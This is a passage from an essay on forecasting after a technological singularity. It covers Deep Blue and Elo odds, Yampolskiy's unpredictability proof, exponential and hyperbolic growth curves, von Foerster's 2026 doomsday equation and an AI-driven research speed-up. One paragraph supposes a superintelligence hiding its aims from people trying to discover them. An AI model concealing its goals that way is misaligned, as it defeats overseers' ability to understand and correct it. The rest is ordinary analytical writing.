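The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, in 1997. Yudkowsky used it to sum up the strong claim of Vinge's school: to know where Deep Blue would move, you must play at Deep Blue's level. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

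1. Anyone who could always tell where Deep Blue would move could play chess at its level, simply by making those moves.
2. A weaker player cannot play at its level.
3. So a weaker player cannot always tell where Deep Blue would move.
4. A superintelligence would be to us what Deep Blue is to a weaker player, in practically every field and not only in chess.
5. So we cannot always tell what a superintelligence would do.
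6. So the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.

The argument is fairly convincing until its last step, because we might often be unable to predict what a superintelligence would do and still know a good deal about the future it would bring about. Most of the dispute is about how much we could know about that future.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, opens with Vinge's recollection that he once tried to write something like the story of the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Campbell overstated the difficulty. Arthur Conan Doyle could write a detective who thought faster than he did, because he chose the culprit first and then had weeks to invent a deduction that takes Sherlock Holmes a second. But Doyle could not give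 Holmes an idea that he couldn't think of himself.

### What Yampolskiy's proof shows

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presented the argument as a proof. He defined unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict each step an intelligent system will take to achieve its ultimate goals, even when we know those goals. He argued that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. Since a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, he concluded that no person could accurately predict its decisions.

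The proof shows only that nobody can predict every decision "precisely and consistently", which means that each forecaster will get at least one decision wrong. It doesn't establish how many errors a forecaster will make or limit how good the other guesses can be. The proof is consistent with an amateur correctly predicting 99 of every 100 moves that Deep Blue makes. That amateur would get through a forty-move game without an error only about two times in three, and a single error can lose a game of chess. The amateur would therefore be a weaker player than Deep Blue, as the proof requires, but still an excellent forecaster of its moves.

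Yampolskiy accepts that unpredictability limits how accurate predictions can be but does not prevent them from being better than random. Nielsen's standard is much easier to meet than Yampolskiy's because it requires only that some outcomes be likelier than others. A superintelligence could therefore be unpredictable in Yampolskiy's sense and still fairly predictable in Nielsen's.

We also cannot exactly predict many minds that are no more intelligent than ours. A grandmaster cannot predict which mistake a beginner will make next, and hardly anyone can predict word for word what a friend will say at dinner. So our inability to predict a superintelligence exactly does not, on its own, set it apart from other minds.

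The proof also doesn't show that anyone who can predict a decision must be as smart as whoever makes it. A person with a copy of Deep Blue's program and enough computing power could predict its moves by running the copy, without knowing anything about chess. We could keep the proof valid by saying that the person and the copy together play at Deep Blue's level, but then it applies to forecasters together with their tools, and it no longer follows that humans must be the weaker side. People who watch grandmaster games today often have a chess engine that is stronger than both players. Forecasters in a world of superintelligence might have similar help, although they would need some reason to trust it.

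Yampolskiy also appeals to results in computer science. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide for every program whether it will show some given non-trivial behaviour. Under Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, the only way to find out what some programs do is to run them. But these limits hold even for programs with no intelligence, so they support the general-limit view better than the distinct-barrier view. They may also still allow coarse predictions. Yampolskiy himself cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, simple programs that update a grid of cells by a fixed rule, and found that the large-scale behaviour could be predictable even when there was no shortcut to the details.

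The core of the proof closely resembles Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge. In both, an exact forecast would already contain what it was meant to predict, whether next year's physics or a superhuman mind's decision.

People can usually explain next year's physics to one another once they have it, whereas a superintelligence might act on ideas that nobody could explain to us. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, called an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. In the strong form, which Yampolskiy quotes, the agent wins by using options that we "couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand" even if we glimpsed them in advance.

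One argument that we could not forecast a more intelligent mind comes from history. People in the tenth century could not have imagined the strategies open to people in the twentieth, so we should not assume we are the first generation to know all the laws that matter. But people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. The gap came from a thousand years of accumulated knowledge, not from greater native intelligence. The example therefore shows how severe the ordinary limit on forecasting can be, but gives no direct evidence that a more intelligent mind would add a further limit.

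### Predicting the result without the moves

The main reply to the argument from Deep Blue is that a forecaster can often predict where a process will end without predicting how it will get there. Chess makes it possible to put numbers on this. Players' strength is usually expressed in Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

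*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a gap of 400 points, the power of ten is one tenth, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

A chess spectator knows the rules and the players' ratings but can't tell good moves from bad. In the middle of a game, a player often has about thirty legal moves, so the spectator has about a 3 percent chance of guessing the next one, which leaves nearly five bits of uncertainty. But the spectator can still give the stronger player a 91 percent chance of winning, ignoring draws, which leaves less than half a bit of uncertainty about the winner.

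The contrast grows with the length of the match. A match of ten games contains several hundred moves that the spectator cannot predict, yet if the games are independent and none is drawn, the chance that the stronger player fails to win the match is only about one in a thousand. The contrast also grows with the difference in strength, since a gap of 800 points raises the expected score to 0.99. Most of the forecasts discussed so far became harder with distance, but the result of a match becomes easier to predict as the match gets longer, even though the details become harder.

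Kasparov said in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* that he did not think the best humans played against machines any more, because "you know the outcome".

This combination of ignorance about actions and confidence about results is called "Vingean uncertainty." *Vingean uncertainty* describes us as less confident that we can predict a sufficiently intelligent program's exact actions, and more confident of their final outcome. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves because it played better than they did, but they still knew that it would try to win. Yampolskiy describes the developers of IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and AlphaZero, which played board games, in the same way.

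The same article uses a thought experiment to show that this confidence does not come from hidden knowledge of the moves. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves by lottery, using exactly those probabilities. On every turn, your expectations about the two players' next moves are identical, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

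An unlikely move means something different from each player. Suppose you give a total probability of 5 percent to moves that look like blunders, because Deep Blue might have a reason to play one that you cannot see. RandomBlue will play at least one of these moves in about 87 percent of forty-move games, for no reason. When Deep Blue plays one, you should suspect that the move is better than it looks. A surprising move by a stronger player should make you more confident that the player will win. Yudkowsky has contrasted this creative kind of surprise with "the noisy unpredictability of a random number generator".

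So a list of probabilities for each separate action can leave out much of what a forecaster knows. This is possible only because the forecaster cannot calculate the whole game. Someone who could would be able to work out everything knowable about the result from the moves.

### What the forecaster has to know

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict before getting into the car that they will reach the airport. He can do this without knowing where the journey starts, as long as he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight and has enough planning skill and knowledge of the city to get there.

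One reader replied that there is nothing strange about predicting a result without predicting the actions that lead to it, since we can do this with a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature far ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The result is predictable because the system adjusts its actions to produce it. A forecaster who uses this method does not need to match the system's intelligence, but does need to know what result it is set to produce.

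In chess, the rules supply the setting, and Deep Blue's programmers wrote its aim into the code. The makers of today's leading AI systems mostly train them instead, and have to infer their aims from tests and behaviour. If Yudkowsky's friend secretly meant to drive him somewhere else, the friend's skill would make a forecast that they would reach the airport less accurate. Likewise, if we have misjudged a superintelligence's aims, the better it is at achieving them, the more certain our forecast is to fail.

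Superior intelligence could also make a machine's aims harder to discover. We already often misjudge the motives of people no cleverer than we are, and a machine that wanted to hide its aims would presumably be better at hiding them than we would be at discovering them. This is a more serious obstacle to forecasting than our inability to guess the machine's moves, and neither the Elo formula nor the airport example removes it.

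Sometimes a forecaster knows the aim only in very general terms, such as Yampolskiy's example, "make the world better." People disagree so widely about what a better world would be that this rules out very little. Even when the aim is precise, a great many paths may lead to it, most of which, he argues, have bad side effects. Yudkowsky cared only about reaching the airport, but a cyclist on the same road would care a good deal about the car's route and speed. Similarly, for people who live alongside a superintelligence, how it pursues an aim might matter as much as whether it succeeds.

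The reply also depends on a clear difference in strength. The Elo formula gives two players with equal ratings an expected score of 0.5 each, however brilliant they are. If several superintelligences of similar ability wanted incompatible things, we could not predict the winner from their ability. Skill also helps little where luck decides the outcome. No amount of intelligence makes a player likely to win at a fair roulette wheel with legitimate bets.

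Finally, the rules of chess limit what a program can do. Yudkowsky points out that a beginner cannot imagine everything a strong program might do in the game, but can be quite sure about what it will not do outside it. A superintelligence acting in the world at large would have far fewer such limits. Some would remain in fields we know thoroughly. Yampolskiy quotes an example from chemistry, in which even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. Limits based on human psychology are much less certain, because psychology is complicated and people have often discovered surprising ways to influence one another.

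Forecasters can still infer something about a mind when they don't know its aim. *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that if we found a huge alien machine, we might recognise pipes that hold their shape and cables that carry power efficiently. We could then infer that something intelligent had designed the machine and that it used energy for some purpose, even if we couldn't tell whether it was a hospital or a weapon. This supports a few broad expectations about what a superintelligence would find useful.

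### Goldfish, insects and companies

Vinge doubted that we can even think sensibly about superior minds, which the argument so far has assumed. In the 1998 debate, Hanson summed up Vinge's view as the claim that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Vinge kept the comparison, writing that the change would very likely be on the order of the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or a goldfish. He thought past technological horizons had been within reach of "the innate flexibility of the human mind", but that this one would very likely be qualitatively greater.

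Hanson expected people to understand a good deal about many possible minds, including minds much more capable than ours. He rejected the idea that creatures can be ranked on a single scale of comprehension, with each one a mystery to those below it. Goldfish fail to understand us, he argued, mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a very wide range of claims, and humans are already general in this sense. Even a very stupid computer can follow almost anything we explain to it in enough detail. Hanson saw little reason to think that any concepts we still lack could not be explained to us.

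Damien Sullivan, another participant, made a similar point using computers. One machine may have thousands of times more memory than another and run far faster, yet both can in principle carry out the same computations. A difference in kind would be like that between a computer and a wristwatch. Sullivan saw no evidence that any mind was that far above ours.

This is a good objection to the goldfish analogy, but something possible "in principle" may take a very long time. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million chess positions a second. A person who knew its program and checked one position a second by hand, without sleeping, would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search. That person could understand how Deep Blue chose its moves but could not predict the next one before it was played. Hanson defended understanding of a mind's general nature, which can support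 forecasts of what the mind will try to do and what it will find difficult, but not of its particular ideas.

*Incomprehensible Minds*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list, notes that older researchers in the sciences of mind complain that each generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. This could be because the important concepts are beyond us, but it could also be because researchers have already found most of the basic ones, or because they don't read their predecessors. The complaint is therefore not much evidence for or against a limit on what we can understand.

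The cryptographer Hal Finney (1998) took the analogy more literally. He observed that insects probably understand nothing at all, so it is unfair to ask whether they understand humans. The proper question is whether the rough model of the world built into their instincts works for humans in its own terms, and often it does. A butterfly that flees from large animals also flees from people with nets. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches live among humans very successfully without predicting anything else about them. By analogy, we might correctly predict the aspects of superhuman behaviour that matter to us, even if we could not understand most of it.

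But Finney's examples are the insects that did well. In the nineteenth century, the Rocky Mountain locust formed some of the largest swarms ever recorded. It was extinct soon after 1900, probably because settlers ploughed up the river valleys where it laid its eggs. No instinct for avoiding large animals could have helped, since the settlers were hardly thinking about the locusts. The analogy therefore supports some prediction of a superior mind, but a simple model that handles ordinary encounters may still miss the action that matters most.

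Sullivan argued that companies can already produce things no single person can fully understand. He had heard that this was true of the Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel. He also argued that a chief executive's decisions draw on more prior processing than any individual could do. He concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the singularity has already happened or is happening now.

People make useful forecasts about organisations whose work they only partly understand. An analyst can estimate how many aircraft Boeing will deliver next year without knowing how the wings are attached, because the order book, the factories and the company's interest in selling aircraft are fairly well known. This counts against any general rule that a forecaster must understand everything a system does in order to forecast it.

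But a company is easier to forecast than a superintelligence. Every part of a 747 has someone who understands it and can explain it to others in ordinary language. The company has familiar human aims, and laws and rivals limit how it can pursue them. It is superhuman because of the quantity of human thought it combines. That is closer to what Vinge called weak superhumanity than to the better kind of mind he was concerned with, so Sullivan's example does not settle whether we could forecast that kind of mind.

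Sullivan also saw that how intelligent a forecaster must be depends on what they are trying to predict. If human beings dissolved into a soup of shared thinking abilities, a science-fiction writer could no longer imagine stories about them, but an economist might observe "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP".

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher minds in some general way, though perhaps slowly. He had only an intuition against it, which had weakened by then. He also acknowledged that several of his reasons rested on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like, in particular on analogies with distributed computer systems. This is a problem for the strong claim, because explaining why we could not understand such minds requires knowing something about them.

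He also conceded in the open debate that a person who became more than human would see the change more as a horizon than as a singularity. The barrier would then exist only for people who stayed as they were. He was not sure this exception mattered much, because he doubted that someone so greatly changed would still be the same person. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, whom we would hardly call an enhanced embryo.

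### What the argument leaves standing

Suppose developers build a superintelligence and give it the task of ending malaria. A forecaster who was sure that it had adopted this aim and had the necessary resources could reasonably expect malaria to end, but could not say whether the superintelligence would use a vaccine, an altered mosquito or something no biologist has thought of. If we could identify the best method beforehand, we would hardly need the machine to find it. Later inventions that depended on its methods would be equally hard to foresee, and so would many of the side effects.

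A forecaster could still rule out some outcomes. The machine would not end malaria by sending a cure faster than light or by producing vaccine without materials and energy. These exclusions come from what we know about the world, so they hold whatever the machine is thinking. Rough estimates of quantities could still be valid for the same reason, as long as they did not depend on which method the machine chose.

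A forecaster who did not know the machine's actual goals could not make even the forecast about malaria. Bostrom has suggested that one could predict much of a post-singularity world from the values of the people who make the first superintelligence, but this too assumes that the machine ends up with the values they intended.

The argument from superior minds therefore supports the distinct-barrier view, but only for a narrower claim than Unpredictability. Methods and inventions become very hard to predict once more intelligent minds are choosing them, whether progress is fast or slow. Predicting results depends mostly on how well we know those minds' aims, which a forecaster could know without being nearly as intelligent.

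## Is the steep part of the progress curve a real turning point?

The other reason people give for expecting a barrier is the speed of change. They usually illustrate it with a curve of technological progress that runs almost flat for centuries, bends upwards, and then becomes very steep. If the steepness is a real feature of progress, there is a date after which change becomes too fast to follow, but that date means very little if the steepness comes from the way people draw the graph.

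### Kurzweil's curve and Kelly's reply

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that before the middle of this century the growth of technology would be "so steep as to appear essentially vertical". He added that the growth rates would still be finite, and that history would seem to rupture only to people who had not enhanced themselves. He thought his own time was close to the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable.

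Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, replied in 2006 on his blog, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. His main objection follows from a property of exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time. If a quantity *x* grows at a constant rate *g*, then

*x*(*t* + *s*) = *e*^(*gs*) × *x*(*t*).

The right-hand side is the old curve multiplied by a number that depends only on the delay *s*. Redrawing the graph *s* years later, with the vertical axis shrunk to fit the page, therefore gives exactly the same picture.

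On a thirty-year graph of a quantity that doubles every year, half of the curve's height comes from the final year and more than 99 percent from the final seven, so the first 23 years look flat. If the graph is extended by ten years and rescaled to fit the page, the old peak stands at about a thousandth of the new height, and the steep part is again at the right-hand edge. Kelly reproduced graphs by Philip Winston that show the earlier steep part flattening each time the curve is extended. Kelly concluded that the singularity is always near, and that someone who drew the graph in 1800 would have expected it just as soon.

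Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the same property in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, although it is one smooth curve. He opens the essay by saying that we are past the event horizon, then forecasts what AI systems will do in 2026 and 2027.

Kelly's objection rules out the knee of the curve as a real turning point, because the knee moves whenever someone redraws the graph. It doesn't rule out turning points set by something outside the curve. In Kurzweil's parable, a man goes on holiday because lily pads cover less than 1 percent of his lake, and after seven more doublings they have covered it and killed his fish. The pads' growth curve has no special point, but the lake has a limited area, so the pads fill it on a particular date. Machine ability could also grow smoothly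 and still pass human ability on a particular date. The shape of the curve doesn't show when that would happen, so a forecaster has to know where human ability lies on it.

Kurzweil also made a stronger claim, that the rate of progress itself was doubling every decade. Kelly's objection does not apply to this claim, because doubling times would keep shrinking and graphs drawn in different years would no longer match. A year's worth of progress at the pace of 2000 would take about eleven days in 2050 and less than nine hours in 2100. Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He seems to have applied each decade's final rate to the whole decade, since adding up the progress continuously gives a little under 15,000 years.

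Even this kind of growth never reaches infinity. But it would overtake processes that take a fixed time, such as training a doctor or passing a law, and the dates when it did so would not depend on how the graph is drawn. Whether progress accelerates like this is an empirical question, and one of Kurzweil's main charts has a serious flaw.

### Charts that count back from the present

The chart, *Countdown to Singularity*, plots major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

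On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the span from ten billion to one billion years ago is as wide as the span from a hundred to ten years ago, and the present is infinitely far away. Suppose the events on such a chart happened 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. Each gap is half the time remaining until today, so the points fall on a straight line and the gaps shrink toward zero at the present. A historian in 1800 who picked milestones in the same way would have found the gaps shrinking toward zero in 1800.

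People may well pick milestones this way unintentionally. Sandberg warns that we have more data about recent times and that recent events may seem more dramatic, so a list of "major events" can cluster near the present even if nothing has sped up. Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before Kelly was writing. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, the singularity fell in the present.

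Kelly also mistakenly wrote that exponential growth gives a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. It does so only when the vertical axis alone is logarithmic. A straight line on *Countdown to Singularity* would instead mean that the pace of events becomes infinite at a particular date. But whoever draws the chart has chosen that date in advance by measuring time back from today. A fair test would be to leave the date open and find the one that makes the line straightest.

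### Growth with a date of its own

Some growth does reach infinity at a definite time. Suppose that

d*x*/d*t* = *a* × *x*^(1 + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. If *b* is above zero, the growth rate rises as *x* gets larger, and the growth is hyperbolic. Starting from a value *x*₀, the solution reaches infinity after a time

*t*\* = 1 / (*a* × *b* × *x*₀^*b*).

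When *b* is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the next ones take one year, half a year, a quarter, and so on, so all the doublings together take four years. An observer who starts measuring after the first doubling will find that two years are left, and one who starts after the second will find that one year is left, so both arrive at the same date. Under exponential growth, each observer would instead see the curve become steep near the end of their own graph, at a date that depends on where the graph ends.

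The example also shows why nobody should take the infinity literally. After ten doublings, about a day and a half remains. After twenty, two minutes remain, and the next doubling has to take one minute. Long before then, some step such as shipping a part or running an experiment would take longer than the formula allows.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, contributed one remark on this to Hanson's 1998 discussion: "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly. Power fails, supplies run short, and a small group that races ahead still depends on everyone else for its physical needs. Mathematically, we can subtract a term that stands for this resistance. With *b* equal to 1, the equation might become

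d*x*/d*t* = *a* × *x*² − *c* × *x*³,

and growth then stops when *x* reaches *a*/*c*. Not every resistance is enough, though. If we subtract *c* × *x* instead, the infinity survives whenever *x* starts above *c*/*a*, because the square outgrows it. The resistance has to grow faster than whatever drives the growth.

Benford's remark also leaves open how high the ceiling is. If the ceiling in the four-year example is a million times the starting value, growth follows the original schedule almost exactly until shortly before the end. It would not reach infinity, but people would still live through a nearly millionfold increase in four years.

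### Why early data cannot settle the shape

Growth that meets a ceiling usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, is steepest in the middle and then levels off. The simplest version is the logistic equation, in which the relative growth rate falls linearly as the quantity rises toward the ceiling. At 1 percent of the ceiling, that rate is only 1 percent lower than it would be with no ceiling. If measurements are uncertain by 7 percent, which is good for historical data, an exponential curve and an S-curve are hard to tell apart until the quantity is fewer than four doublings from the ceiling.

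Exponential and hyperbolic growth are just as hard to separate over a short period. For a quantity that now grows at a rate *g*, the time to infinity, *t*\*, simplifies to 1/(*b* × *g*). At 2 percent a year, the quantity reaches infinity in 50 years if *b* is 1, 500 years if *b* is 0.1, and 5,000 years if *b* is 0.01. If *b* is zero, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. All four curves start at the same growth rate, so only a long run of data can show which one applies.

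Sometimes even a long run of data doesn't settle whether change is about to slow down. The physicist Theodore Modis collected evolutionary turning points from many sources and concluded that an S-curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway through the history of the universe. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of such shifts was doubling every decade. Modis's curve is steepest at about the present and then levels off, while Kurzweil's keeps getting steeper.

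### Friday, 13 November 2026

The most famous date on which a growth curve was predicted to reach infinity passed three weeks ago. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. They added that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

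Biologists had usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population can organise itself better against hunger and disease, so its growth rate should rise with its size. This gives hyperbolic growth, and when they fitted the curve to 24 estimates of past world population they obtained

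*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 percent. In terms of the earlier equation, *b* comes out at about 1.01, so each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. (The paper prints this fraction as 0.445, but its own equations give 0.50.)

Unlike Kurzweil's chart, the world population curve in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" has a date fixed by the data, when population would become infinite. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted that date to within 300 years from the evidence available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their estimates would have converged on one year, whereas an illusory turning point would have moved later with each observer.

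The choice of 13 November was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years. Even that range was too narrow, because it allowed only for scatter around the curve and not for the chance that the curve had the wrong form. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve, notes that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent rises from 0.99 to 1.17.

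The table compares the formula with the actual mid-year population. The actual figures come from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World* for 1960 and 1970, from Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050* for 1980 to 2020, and from the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) for this year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula divided by actual |
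|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 0.90 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.97 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 1.15 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.8 | 3.7 |
| 2026 | about 480 | 8.2 | about 58 |

For three decades the real population was larger than the formula's prediction. In 1987 the cybernetics researcher Stuart Umpleby published a paper in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, according to the list of follow-ups on his website. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, which is about when its prediction overtook the real population.

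But the law behind the formula had failed much earlier. It required the growth rate to keep rising, and the growth rate of the world population peaked in 1963 at just over 2 percent a year (Ortiz-Ospina 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). In the 1960s the population grew by 22 percent, while the formula predicted 18. In the 1970s it grew by 20 percent, close to the predicted 21. In the 1980s it grew by only 18.5 percent, far below the predicted 27. The total still looked right because the population had grown faster than predicted in the 1960s, so anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the failure about fifteen years late.

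Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for. The economist Michael Kremer's model of long-run growth helps explain why this mattered so much. In the version Sandberg sets out, more people produce more inventions, inventions raise output, and the extra output supports more people until everyone is back at subsistence. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, as von Foerster assumed. In the twentieth century, extra output stopped leading to more people because richer families used their income for things other than more children. If output could instead buy machines that make inventions, output and inventions might again increase each other.

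Cohen's remark is a little unfair to the paper, whose last part is about choosing to have fewer children. The three called for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and estimated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate roughly in half. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The population is still growing because death rates have also fallen.

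Von Foerster probably never believed his doomsday prediction. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with him, describes it as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Part of von Foerster's point was that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt and regulate themselves. MacEachern (2026) went through von Foerster's papers and, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, was less sure that anyone can recover his full intention. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he defended the article in *Science* without ever saying it was a joke.

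### Infinite dates for the world economy

Later researchers tried to find such a date in economic data. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) fitted hyperbolic curves to population, world output and stock prices, allowing for waves around the trend that speed up as the date approaches. They put the date at 2052, give or take ten years. Population growth had already peaked, which they took as a sign that the transition to a new regime had begun. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, they wrote that such singularities do not occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

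David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a more careful model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC and added random shocks at every moment, so the model gives a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. The middle estimate for the date of infinite output was 2047. But recent growth has been slower than the model would predict, and von Foerster's formula began to fail the same way. Roodman took the result as a reason to think the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth makes it look, though he didn't expect output to become infinite.

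Hanson found that a series of exponential growth modes fitted two million years of world output better than a hyperbola. Sandberg describes three modes, hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Each transition was fast compared with the previous mode's doubling time. If Hanson is right, history contains real turning points, but they come from new ways of producing things. Someone with perfect records of the farming economy could have extrapolated its growth for centuries without seeing that industry was coming.

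### After the infinity

An infinity in a growth model probably marks the place where some factor left out of the model becomes important. Sandberg compares it to the infinity in Newton's law of gravity, by which two points of matter falling straight towards each other reach infinite speed when they meet. That infinity comes from treating the objects as points. Real stones touch before it happens, and anyone who knows what they are made of can predict roughly how they will bounce.

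Population is a good test because the date at which von Foerster's formula gives an infinite population has now passed. The United Nations (2024) projects that the number of people will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the Census Bureau expects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. Both forecasts continue past that date without a break. Demographers make them by tracking births and deaths, a method that already worked well when von Foerster wrote. The United Nations' *World Population Totals for 1980* shows that its 1957 projection for the year 2000 was 6.28 billion and its 1963 projection was 6.13 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, and the formula gave 7.0 billion. The highest projection, made in 1968, missed by only 7 percent.

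The date when the formula gave an infinite population was also a poor guide to when the change would come. A law that leads to infinity on a certain date must fail before then, but it can fail at any earlier time. This one failed about half a century early, and no sudden break followed. The formula also contained no information about what would replace it. Famine, war, crowding and small families would all have kept the population finite. To know which to expect, someone in 1960 had to look at contraception, schooling and child mortality.

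It was unusually easy, however, to predict what would follow this infinity, because most of the people who will have children in the next twenty years are already alive, and a population cannot double in a month. Technology has no such built-in delay, so change could become very fast before growth breaks from the trend. How fast depends on the limits and delays that the formula leaves out.

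## Could rapid self-improvement make even short-term prediction impossible?

Speed alone could make the near future unpredictable, even if nobody ever built a mind better than ours. Suppose developers build machines no wiser than a good human engineer, but able to redesign themselves. Each improved machine finishes the next redesign sooner, so the improvements come closer together. Before long, a month brings as much change as a decade used to. People living through such a period might know as little about the following year as we know about daily life in 2126.

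This argument doesn't depend on what superior minds would think of, so the replies to the argument from Deep Blue don't apply to it. But it works only if progress becomes that fast and fast progress is harder to predict than slow progress. People who make the argument usually defend the first claim at length and assume the second.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably compress a hundred years of technological progress into less than ten. They illustrate this by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile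 crisis lasts 31 hours.

They expect this because of the growth in research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The mental work that AI can do grows about 25-fold a year, because models of a given ability become roughly ten times cheaper to run and the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, the total will grow at nearly AI's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades, and that this could happen well within one.

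A thousand times more research effort would not bring a thousand times more progress, and they allow for this with a formula from growth economics:

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*),

where *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and *α* is a constant. The exponent *λ*, which they set at 0.75, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β*, set at 2.4, makes further progress harder as technology advances. With effort growing at 4 percent a year, technology improves at a steady 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year. To make progress ten times faster at once, effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, and then grow by 40 percent a year to hold that pace. Over a decade this comes to about a 620-fold increase. Their conservative scenario has a ten-million-fold increase, which gives more than 300 years' worth of progress.

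The formula treats thought as the only input to research, although drug trials and particle physics also need time and equipment. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a different formula, in which extra researchers help less and less because some experiments must wait for others to finish. The ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before they allow for discoveries becoming harder. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

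They also argue that progress would speed up unevenly, which matters a good deal for forecasting. If every process in history sped up equally, history would take the same course, only sooner. But faster technology would not make people think, talk or learn any faster, and many institutions would keep their old timetables. A tenfold speed-up in technology would be like living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations, believed that the Americans would have chosen a quite different and riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

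MacAskill and Moorhouse are concerned with bad decisions, but uneven speed would also make forecasts worse. Forecasters learn from the past how fast and slow processes interact. Suppose a regulator takes two years to approve a product, and a new generation appears every two years. If the generations came ten times faster, ten would appear during one review. The regulator might approve them all together, give up, or ban the whole category, and its record would not help much in predicting which. Uneven speed-ups therefore add some uncertainty even if we count time in developments instead of years.

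### Fast change can be easy to predict

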